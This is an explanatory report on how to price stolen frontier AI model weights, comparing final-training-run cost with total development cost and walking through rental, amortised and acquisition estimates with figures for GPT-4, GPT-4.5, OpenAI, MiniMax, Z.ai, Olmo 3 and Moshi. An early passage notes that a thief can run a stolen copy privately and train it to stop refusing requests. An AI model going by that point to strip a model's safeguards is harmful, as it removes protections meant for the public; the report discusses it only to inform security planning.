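# Final training run cost or total development cost: what stolen frontier model weights are worth

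## What does it mean to put a price on stolen model weights?

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model starts as a fixed structure, called its architecture, filled with more or less random numbers. Training runs huge amounts of text through that structure and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. After training, the weights encode almost everything the model can do, and anyone who loads them into the right architecture can run the model. The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes of storage.

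RAND (2024), a US research organisation's study of how to secure model weights, describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute (the processing power used in training). Making the weights again would require all three, but a thief with a copy needs far less: chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the architecture, which might be worked out from the weights themselves. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, added in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief would also want some skill in machine learning. The developer's safeguards would offer little protection, because the thief can run the copy in private and train it to stop refusing requests.

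Stealing model weights means copying them, so the owner still has the model. James Lewis and Stewart Baker made this point about cyber-espionage in general in a report for the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Intellectual Property Watch's *Report Challenges Assumptions On IP Valuation And Cybercrime* (2013) quotes them: "Stolen information is not really gone." An insurer can value a warehouse burglary by listing the missing goods and looking up what they sell for. This is hard to do for stolen weights because nothing is missing, and because developers seldom sell their best weights outright, so there is rarely a market price. People therefore tend to use what the model cost to make instead.

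The cost of a model can mean the computing bill for the training run that produced it, or everything the developer spent to reach it. The choice can change the price severalfold. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs made up only about a tenth to a quarter of research computing at the three companies they examined.

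### Where the money goes

Spending on a model follows a rough order, with a good deal of overlap, and begins with ideas and ablations. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a model or its training to see what that component contributes. Developers run many of them because intuition is a poor guide. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building a small language model named SmolLM3, notes that scientific papers look like ideal training text but can make small models worse. To save compute, developers run ablations on smaller models and less text. Hugging Face's standard test used a model with 1 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 45 billion tokens of text, and took eight chips about a day and a half. The finished model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens.

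The developer next does de-risking runs, which are smaller trial runs to find problems before the final one. Hugging Face considers a change derisked once tests show that it improves the target abilities, or brings another benefit such as lower memory use, without unacceptable harm elsewhere. In its experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps a small model may not help at full size. The trials therefore have to approach the scale of the real run, which makes them more expensive. They can still miss problems, as when Hugging Face had to restart its main run after 1 trillion tokens.

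Developers pay for training data partly through purchases and partly through chip time. RAND notes that they often scrape text from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. They also generate some of it with other models, and Denain and Wu list this synthetic data among the uses of research computing. An estimate that covers only purchases or only chip time will therefore be too low. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), one of the most thorough public attempts to estimate the cost of whole models, explicitly leaves out data acquisition.

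The final training run is the run that produces the model the developer releases. It has two parts. Pre-training teaches the model to predict bulk text, and post-training then shapes its behaviour through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score. Denain and Wu count both parts as the final run. Cottier and colleagues exclude fine-tuning, a form of post-training, and group it with experiments and failed attempts. Two published figures for "the final run" can therefore differ even if neither is mistaken.

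In their staff costs, Cottier and colleagues count the salaries and share awards of the researchers, engineers and managers on a project, but not those of operations or data-centre employees.

Development compute is all the chip time a developer uses for research and development, including final training runs. Total development cost is the cost of that compute plus data, staff and other spending. Analysts often quote the training share, which is spending on final training runs divided by spending on development compute, so it excludes staff costs.

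SmolLM3 is one of the few models with a published computing budget. The main pre-training run took 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip most developers train on). Ablations, a restart and debugging took another 161,280, so the main run accounted for about 63% of the total. That share is higher than at the three companies above because Hugging Face was scaling up a recipe that had worked for its previous model, the architecture was much like one Meta had already published, and the budget covers only pre-training. A developer trying untested methods should expect to use a larger share of its computing on experiments.

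Total development cost, the larger figure, is also harder to assign to a single model. One technique may go into several models, and some runs produce a model that the developer never releases. *The cost method*, part of the World Intellectual Property Organization's guide to valuing inventions, recommends a form of accounting used by universities, which separates a project's direct costs from costs the institution would bear anyway, such as permanent staff and premises, and from general overheads such as human resources. An AI developer's final training run is clearly a direct cost. Much of the rest is shared, so somebody has to decide how much of a year's experiments to charge to the stolen model.

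### One developer, several prices

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model whose developer spent 100 units of money on the final training run and 900 on everything else (ablations, de-risking runs, failed runs, data and staff), and that the whole 900 belongs to this model. The final run is then 10% of the total cost. If 500 of the 900 went on chip time, the final run would be about 17% of the 600 spent on compute.

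| Quantity | What it measures | For this developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's spending | What the developer paid to get the model | 1,000 |
| Reproduction cost | Making the same model again by the same method | 100 for the owner; up to about 1,000 for an outsider without the method |
| Replacement cost | Getting an equally useful model by the cheapest means now available | Often neither |
| Avoided cost | What the thief would have had to spend without the theft | 100, 1,000 or neither, depending on the thief |
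| Owner's loss | How much worse off the owner is | Not a cost of making anything |

The owner has already spent the money, so what WIPO calls the creation cost stays at 1,000 no matter who steals the model or what happens afterwards.

Most of the confusion starts with reproduction cost, because two people can use the term correctly and differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether the person doing the reproducing already has the method. *The Cost Approach* (Fazzini, 2018), a textbook chapter on business valuation, defines it as the cost of making an asset again with the same materials and specifications. If a fire destroyed this developer's only copy of the weights but spared its code, data and notes, the developer could run the last step again for about 100, without repeating ablations whose results it already knows. An outsider who lacked the notes and had to make the same discoveries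 would spend closer to 1,000. WIPO tells valuers that reproduction cost should reflect every cost of bringing an invention to its current state, which also gives 1,000.

Fazzini defines replacement cost as the current market price of a similar asset of equivalent utility, so the replacement need not be the same model. It may come from a newer and more efficient training method, a comparable model that another developer has published for free, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. If one of these delivers an equally useful model for 30, the replacement cost is 30, regardless of the developer's 1,000. WIPO, quoting an international valuation standard, limits reproduction cost to cases where a modern equivalent would cost more than a replica, or where only a replica would do the job. Valuers who followed that rule would not use reproduction cost where a cheaper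 equivalent exists.

The answer also depends on who is doing the replacing. WIPO borrows an example in which an inventor has spent $50,000 on a technology and offers a licence for $100,000. One firm estimates that it could engineer around the invention for $20,000, plus $20,000 for somebody else's patent and $20,000 for a year's delay. The licence is therefore worth $60,000 to that firm, which declines it. A second firm puts the same kinds of cost at $120,000 and accepts. Neither decision depends on the $50,000 the inventor spent. The first firm's estimate also includes the cost of delay, which a tally of computing bills leaves out. Time may matter a great deal for weights, since Nevo thought that stealing them might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

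Avoided cost depends on the thief. A rival laboratory that already knew the method and lacked only the chip time avoids about 100. A newcomer that would have had to discover everything avoids 1,000, or more if its researchers are less skilled than the owner's. A thief that would otherwise have downloaded a free model of similar quality avoids almost nothing. Avoided cost equals replacement cost when the thief would have taken the cheapest route open to it. The two differ when it would have insisted on building its own model for prestige or independence.

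How much less a follower spends than the pioneer is an empirical question. Denain and Wu reason that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. That supports a figure nearer 100 than 1,000. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* supports a higher figure. It reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that work behind the leading American ones, still spend much more computing on experiments than on final runs. Followers evidently still have to run many experiments, so 100 looks too low for most thieves who would otherwise have built a model themselves, but the evidence does not show that they need the full 900. Nevo said that a thief with the weights bypasses at least hundreds of millions of dollars and "probably in practice a lot more", because direct training cost leaves out talent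 and infrastructure. The first part of that estimate relies on published prices for training runs. Nevo gives no figure for the second part, which corresponds to the 900 here.

### What the owner loses

None of this measures the harm to the owner. A theft takes away the owner's exclusivity, which is worth whatever the owner would have earned from it. One disadvantage of cost-based valuation that WIPO lists is that it ignores the future economic value of the thing valued. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, finds the same split in reports of cyber-espionage, where "damage" might mean the cost of developing the stolen information or the loss of future revenues and profits.

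The same developer's loss depends on how the thief uses the weights and how much longer the owner would have sold the model. If the thief is an intelligence agency that keeps the copy for its own analysts, the owner may not lose a single customer. If the thief sells cheap access to people who would have paid the owner 3,000 over the life of the model, the loss could be well above 1,000. If the owner was about to retire the model, even a thief who competed openly might do little commercial damage. The owner spent 1,000 in each case. Using cost to estimate the loss requires an assumption, typically that the model would have earned back roughly what it cost, and plenty of products earn far more or far less than that.

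Harm to other people is even less connected to any figure in the developer's accounts. Nevo worried most that someone would use stolen weights to do something terrible, in which case it would hardly matter that the owner had a better model a few months later.

### Who needs the number

Security planners at AI companies need to put a price on stolen model weights to decide how much protection to buy. They have to estimate both what the company would lose and what an attacker would gain, and the attacker's gain affects who will try to steal the weights. An attacker who could get an equivalent model for much less than the theft would cost has little commercial reason to attempt it.

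Courts need a number to set fines and damages, and some of the law already leans towards one of the quantities above. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* provision refer to research, design and reproduction costs that an organisation "has thereby avoided".

RAND addressed both companies' security teams and policymakers, who want to know how far a theft would advance a rival country and how much public effort prevention deserves. The figures policymakers get are often poor. Lewis and Baker complained that estimates of the value of intellectual property often rest on anecdotes or surveys. CFR adds that much of the survey data on cybercrime comes from victims' own guesses, and that the surveys are often run by security companies, which benefit when hacking looks widespread and serious. If one victim reports what it spent and another reports the sales it expects to lose, the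 total combines two quantities that may be unrelated.

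## How is the cost of a final training run calculated?

Analysts usually have to estimate the cost of a final training run without the developer's accounts. Most estimates start from chip-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. Analysts can price those hours at what the chips would cost to rent, or at the value the chips lose during the run plus the electricity they use. They can instead count the full purchase price of the hardware, regardless of the hours used. These methods can give very different figures. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated about $40 million for lost value and electricity, and $800 million to buy the hardware.

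### Renting the chips

The simplest method multiplies two numbers:

cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

The reported $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a figure of this kind. Choosing the price takes some care because cloud customers can negotiate prices substantially below list prices, as Cottier and colleagues found when they asked for a few quotes. They therefore used the price for a three-year commitment, which they thought was closest to what a developer would pay, even though the typical run in their data lasted only about 33 days.

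Epoch AI used the rental method for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. It had better evidence about the length of the run and the size of the cluster (the linked group of chips that did the training) than about the amount of arithmetic. That evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and Epoch thought the run probably lasted from May to September. The chips were H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Epoch gave a range for each input, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

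| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The middle values for chips, days and price are geometric means (the square root of low times high), which suit estimates that could be wrong by a multiple in either direction. The bottom row overstates the uncertainty, because the cost is $130 million only if all three inputs are at their low ends. If the inputs vary independently, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by any given multiple, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million.

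Epoch has also given rougher figures, which do not quite agree. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) mentions around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but adds in a note that the model's training cost was probably only slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. About $400 million is a fair middle guess, but half or double that would not be surprising.

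### Working back from the arithmetic

Often nobody outside the company knows the chip-hours, but the amount of arithmetic is easier to estimate. Analysts count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For most language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its model database, gives a rule of thumb:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

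Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, this comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Denain and Wu then convert FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

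Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The terms before the price give the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in the rental method.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in a commonly used number format, but in a large run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from each other. Epoch considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs. SmolLM3's 276,480 GPU-hours imply utilisation of roughly 20% of an H100's peak. Denain and Wu assumed a lower range of 15% to 35% for pre-training at the Chinese companies they studied, because they based their estimates on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly.

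A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what Epoch estimates for GPT-4, costs about $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, but about $56 million at 15% and $3.00. This nearly fivefold difference comes from two assumptions that outsiders can seldom check. The number format also affects the cost, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Denain and Wu assumed about 50% more peak chip speed for MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample whose developer used the shortest format.

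Reinforcement learning is harder to price. Much of the work consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task, which uses the chips less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range, the same reinforcement learning is about three times as expensive under the appendix figures. This difference hardly mattered when post-training was about a hundredth of pre-training, as Epoch says it was for most language models until late 2024. It matters more now that developers do much more post-training.

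### Charging for lost value and electricity

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues prefer to calculate a run's cost as the value its hardware lost during the run, which they call the amortised cost, plus electricity. They assume that a chip loses value as fast as new chips improve in performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). A chip then keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two.

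The calculation has two steps:

value at start = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

hardware cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The purchase price includes each chip's share of the servers and networking around it. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of ten, which converts the yearly decline to a continuous rate. The second step treats the loss as a straight line, though it is actually a curve. For a run lasting a full year, this gives a loss of 32% instead of the true 28%, but few runs last that long.

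The estimate of electricity cost is the product of the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it actually draws (about 75% for GPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, the chip-hours, and the average industrial electricity price in the year the model came out. On average, electricity made up 9% of the total cost of a final run, the chips 44%, the rest of the servers 29%, and the network between servers 17%.

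GPT-4 was trained on $800 million of hardware, but the amortised cost of the run was $40 million. If the chips had been available for a year and a half when a three-month run began, they would have been worth about 62% of their purchase price, or $490 million. Three months would have used up about 8% of that, a little under $40 million. These are round numbers for illustration, not Cottier and colleagues' exact inputs. The amortised cost is so small because, when the run ends, the developer still has nearly all of the value the hardware had when it began.

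This method leaves out the cost of replacing broken chips. The team that trained BLOOM, a large multilingual model, saw one or two hardware failures a week on 384 chips. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average, and Nvidia replaces faulty ones under warranty.

The depreciation rate is a judgement, but it has a fairly small effect on the estimated cost. Cottier and colleagues tried 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, the ends of the 90% interval for their rate. On average, costs fell by 15% at the lower rate and rose by 10% at the higher one. A more recent Epoch estimate of the improvement in chips, 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023, falls between the two.

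### Buying the hardware

The acquisition cost is what a developer would have to pay to own the hardware outright:

acquisition cost = cost per chip, with servers and networking × number of chips

Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to cover the network linking servers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page for its database of AI clusters, uses the same factors and adds a 15% discount for bulk buyers. A chip with a list price of $30,000 therefore adds about $61,000 to the estimated cost of a cluster, or $51,000 after the discount, excluding land and buildings.

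Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition costs were generally one to two orders of magnitude above amortised costs. For GPT-4 the ratio was 20. The ratio depends on how old the hardware is and how long the run lasts, so a fixed multiplier can't convert one figure into the other. They suggest using amortised cost to study the economics of training over time, and acquisition cost to see how much capital a newcomer needs and how much it risks.

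### How far apart the methods are, and how far off

On average, rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones. At that ratio, GPT-4 would have cost around $80 million to train on rented chips. Part of the gap presumably comes from things the amortised method leaves out, such as the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit. Cottier and colleagues also expect public rental prices to overstate costs for leading developers, because most of them own their chips or have private deals.

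The gap may have narrowed since. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours. It priced them at rental rates of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and, separately, by depreciation plus electricity. Both methods gave a median of $490 million. But this is only one model, and because both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate.

Chip-hours are one of the largest sources of error in these figures. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for an amortised estimate at 0.3 to 4 times the stated figure, or roughly $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Their range for acquisition cost is narrower, at 0.5 to 2 times the stated figure, or $400 million to $1.6 billion. Epoch's database classes its estimate of GPT-4's compute as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration. That label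 means the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower.

Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against developers' own figures for only two models. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $700,000, so the rental method was closer. For BLOOM, the project's budget and energy records imply that the final run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised method was closer here, at just under $1 million, compared with about $2 million for the rental method. Both models are small by current standards, and the two checks don't show which method is more accurate overall.

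### How fast the cost has grown

The methods agree much more closely on how fast costs are growing than on the cost of any single model. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They found that the amortised cost of the final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Using rental prices gave a factor of 2.5. The growth factor rose to about 3 when they left out models trained on Google's in-house chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess. Extending the 2.4 trend from GPT-4 gives a $1 billion run by the start of 2027.

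Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. This is consistent with two other rates on the same dashboard. The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. Cost growth may have sped up, or the difference from the older trend may come from the choice of models, since the older trend includes image and game-playing systems from 2016 onwards. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply growth of about 3 times a year between the two models.

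If a company's newest model follows the trend, a valuation of its stolen weights based on the previous year's run will be too low by a factor of two to three and a half.

### The newest models

Estimates become scarce after mid-2025. The most recent entry in Epoch AI's table of training costs is Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about $500 million in 2023 dollars. The table also lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, at $50 million and xAI's Grok-2, from August 2024, at $30 million.

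The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers model size, computing power, energy and emissions, but has no section on the dollar cost of training. The 2024 edition published training costs based on cloud prices. The 2026 edition reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. An analyst needs the parameter count and dataset size to calculate how many arithmetic operations a training run used, and the duration to convert a known number of chips into chip-hours.

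OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, both Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president have said that its training run used more than 100,000 GPUs. That is enough to estimate a monthly cost but not the total cost. At the middle price in the GPT-4.5 estimate, 100,000 chips would cost about $150 million per 30 days, but Astra's newer Blackwell chips probably rent for more than H100s.

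A better model can have a cheaper final run. Epoch concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. OpenAI had found ways to get much more out of post-training, so it could start from a smaller pre-trained model. As a rough illustration, Epoch suggested that $2 million of the new post-training on a model pre-trained for $20 million could match $2 million of the old kind on a model pre-trained for $200 million. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thought OpenAI lacked the time and computing power for the necessary experiments. GPT-5's total development probably cost more than GPT-4.5's.

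A valuation based on the final run would therefore price GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks and would probably have been the better model to steal. It is also becoming less clear what counts as part of the final run. Epoch points out that a developer may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the cost of the small model should then include the cost of training the large one.

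### Which method fits which thief

If a thief would otherwise have rented chips, the rental method directly gives the amount it saves by stealing the weights. For GPT-4.5, the middle estimate is $390 million. The calculation should use the rental price the thief could get, which may be well above what OpenAI pays. A newcomer that wants 60,000 chips for four months has less bargaining power than a company that rents them year after year.

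A thief that already owns enough chips, such as a rival laboratory, saves the amortised cost plus electricity, about $40 million for GPT-4. But chips lose value because newer ones appear, whether or not they are in use. If the thief's chips would otherwise have stood idle, the theft therefore saves it little more than the electricity. If they were fully booked, the theft frees them for other work, and the rental price is a better guide to the value of that time.

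A thief that had no chips and could not rent any would have had to buy them to train the model itself. For GPT-4, that would have meant raising $800 million before training could start. The thief could later reuse or sell the cluster, so over several years the cost of the run would fall back towards the amortised figure. Stealing the weights does not avoid the whole purchase, because the thief still needs some chips to run the model. But a group that could never have raised $800 million gains a model it could not have trained at all, so the $40 million figure badly understates what the theft made possible for it.

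## How much do developers spend beyond the final run?

Analysts usually estimate a project's total cost by multiplying the estimated cost of the final run. For computing, the multiplier is total development spending on compute divided by spending on final runs, so a developer that puts a quarter of its computing into final runs has a multiplier of 4. Published multipliers range from 1.2 to about 40, partly because projects differ and partly because analysts count different things. The computing multiplier excludes staff and purchased data, which add to the total.

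### Early estimates for four models

Cottier and colleagues estimated whole-project costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Because they did not know how much computing had gone into experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, they assumed that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2 and a one-in-ten chance that the true figure was outside that range.

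Four pieces of evidence informed the estimated multiplier, which is the ratio of total development computing to that of the final run. OpenAI trained several smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the full model. Judging by their parameters and training tokens, these needed about 14% as much arithmetic as the full model, so the multiplier is almost certainly above 1.14, because that figure leaves out failures and other experiments. The team behind BLOOM spent about 63% of its computing on smaller models, which implies 2.7. Meta's researchers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run. An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure put experimentation at half of training, which implies 1.5, although "training" there included some tuning and retraining that arguably belongs with the experiments. The upper limit of 4 was a judgement that a developer might need several large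 experiments before committing to the final run.

With a multiplier of 2.2, GPT-4's $40 million final run implies roughly $90 million of computing in total. BLOOM and OPT-175B are weak guides to GPT-4, though, because these 2022 models were about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had shown to work two years earlier. A developer trying something new probably has to experiment more.

### What three companies spent

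Denain and Wu's training shares come from company spending, not individual projects. The table adds the final-run spending and multipliers that the shares imply.

| Company | Period of spending | Development compute | Training share | Final runs | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4 |
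| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8 |

The OpenAI figures come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and journalists then reported, and they include a forecast for the last quarter of that year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on computing for training, plus $1 billion on research computing "amortized over multiple years", so the $1 billion was only the part of a larger bill that OpenAI charged to 2024. Epoch assumed the bill was spread over two years, which made it $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch added the two to get $5 billion.

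The two-year assumption has a moderate effect on the estimate. If OpenAI charged all its research computing to the year it was spent, the total would be $4 billion and the multiplier about 8. If it spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the multiplier about 12.5. Epoch also checked that the figures were plausible. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and made a large loss, which is consistent with a total computing bill of around $6 billion.

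For the final runs, Epoch covered the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Its estimates of the computing used for most of them have very wide ranges. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, for example, it assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the computing used for the underlying model. These ranges have little effect on the $480 million total because GPT-4.5, at the middle estimate of $390 million, accounts for about four-fifths of it.

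The Chinese figures have a firmer source, because MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with the models it released from January to December 2025.

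Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs by converting arithmetic into chip-hours and then dollars. They handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the training share, and repeats this 50,000 times. The middle of the results gives the estimate, and their spread shows how far off it could be. In each round, Denain and Wu used the same chip utilisation and rental price for all the models. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low guesses would have partly cancelled out and made the estimate look more certain than it is.

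The development compute figures are what the companies actually spent, while the final runs are priced at an assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. If a company paid less than the assumed price, the estimate overstates the share of its budget that went to final runs. If MiniMax paid $1.50 instead of the middle price of about $2.12, its training share would be 16% and its multiplier about 6. If it paid $3.00, the share would be 32% and the multiplier about 3.

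MiniMax's training share also depends heavily on one model, its video generator Hailuo 02. The company did not disclose enough to determine how much computing the model took, so Denain and Wu estimated its cost at $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They thought this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. The median is between 40% and 56% of the company's final-run spending, depending on which of their figures one uses. When they left out the Hailuo models, the training share fell to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That would raise the multiplier to about 8, close to Z.ai's. The 12.2% is a lower bound, because they could not also remove MiniMax's experiments for Hailuo from the total.

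Z.ai's figure covers fees paid to outside computing companies but not the cost of equipment that Z.ai owns. Denain and Wu think the company does most of its research on rented chips, so the true multiplier is probably only a little above 8.

### Why the company multipliers are higher

All three companies have multipliers at or above the top of the 1.2 to 4 range, partly because their totals cover the whole company. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for basic research, experiments for models it released later, and models it never released. Little of that spending was specific to GPT-4.5.

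Fast growth makes this worse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2024, doubling every six months. Suppose a company spends 10 on final runs and 90 on other computing in a year, but the experiments behind that year's models took place six months before the spending an analyst matches them to. Those experiments would have cost about 45, so the multiplier for those models would be 5.5 instead of 10. The one-quarter lag corrects for only part of this.

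The company figures also measure dollars, whereas Cottier and colleagues scaled up the amount of computing. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between runs, after crashes and during debugging. If experiments achieved two-thirds of the utilisation of final runs, a total cost 10 times that of the final run would correspond to only 7 times as many arithmetic operations. Dollars are the better measure for valuing a theft, since the developer pays for idle chips too.

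Cottier and colleagues use a narrower definition of the final run that excludes fine-tuning. Denain and Wu's multipliers would be even higher if they had used that definition.

### Measurements from open developers

A few developers of openly published models have also released records of the computing used to develop them. These records cover single projects, so they help show how much of the gap comes from company-wide accounting.

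The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, has done this twice. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the electricity used for the institute's early OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and full training runs used 913, a multiplier of 1.5. Development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million chip-hours, a multiplier of 1.7. The full training runs included six small or experimental models that the institute never released, so the multiplier for the released models alone would be slightly higher.

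Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, repeated the exercise for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has one version that follows instructions and another that reasons at length before answering. The final runs took 1.49 million chip-hours and development took another 6.85 million, so the total was 5.6 times the final runs. At $2.12 per chip-hour, the final runs would have cost about $3.1 million and all the computing about $17.7 million. The multiplier can therefore be well above 4 even when it covers one model family rather than a whole company.

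Morrison and colleagues attribute the large rise in one institute's multiplier to the number of stages in modern training. The earlier work mostly involved pre-training, which has one main cycle of experiments. Olmo 3 had at least six stages, and each needed its own choices of data and settings. The 2026 paper compares the new 82% development share with about 50% for the earlier models, but that earlier share was a third according to the 2025 electricity measurements, so the increase was larger than the comparison suggests.

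| Stage of Olmo 3 | Share of chip-hours spent on development | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training (further training on selected text) | 97.5% | 40 |
| Preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 97.1% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% | 11–14 |

Pre-training has the lowest multiplier, 3.2, because its final runs are so large compared with the experiments before them. That figure is within the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The later stages have higher multipliers because their final runs are short and the institute tried many versions of each stage before choosing one. Even the final version of reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the last stages of post-training took about 97,000 chip-hours for the reasoning version and 7,000 for the instruction-following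 one. The chips spent most of that time generating long attempts at problems.

Kyutai, a privately funded laboratory in Paris, had a much higher multiplier. It spent nine months building Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations, and logged 3,534 training runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that final runs accounted for less than 4% of roughly 3 million chip-hours, a multiplier of about 26. Most of the rest went on designing the architecture and tuning settings. Ablations and safety analyses took 11%, mostly after Kyutai had trained the final model. Many of the ablations served to justify design choices in the published paper, so they did not improve the weights.

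The project's average combines two very different ratios. Moshi contains an ordinary language model that Kyutai trained from scratch, and for that part total computing was about 6.5 times the final run. For the speech model, which did something few people had tried, it was about 40 times. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that language-model developers can experiment on small models because years of research have shown how results change with size. Kyutai had much less such research to draw on for speech, so it had to run more experiments at full scale. It was also a new laboratory, so its logs included early research that an established developer would have done under earlier projects.

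Olmo 3 and Kyutai's language model come from different laboratories but have similar multipliers, 5.6 and 6.5, so about 6 is a reasonable figure for a language model that follows a fairly well-known recipe. SmolLM3's 1.6 is a poor guide to such a project because it covers only pre-training. A developer whose new model depends on untested methods could easily spend 10 or more times the cost of its final run. However, Olmo 3 and Moshi are both small by commercial standards, and nobody has published comparable logs for a project the size of GPT-4.5.

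### Failed runs and data

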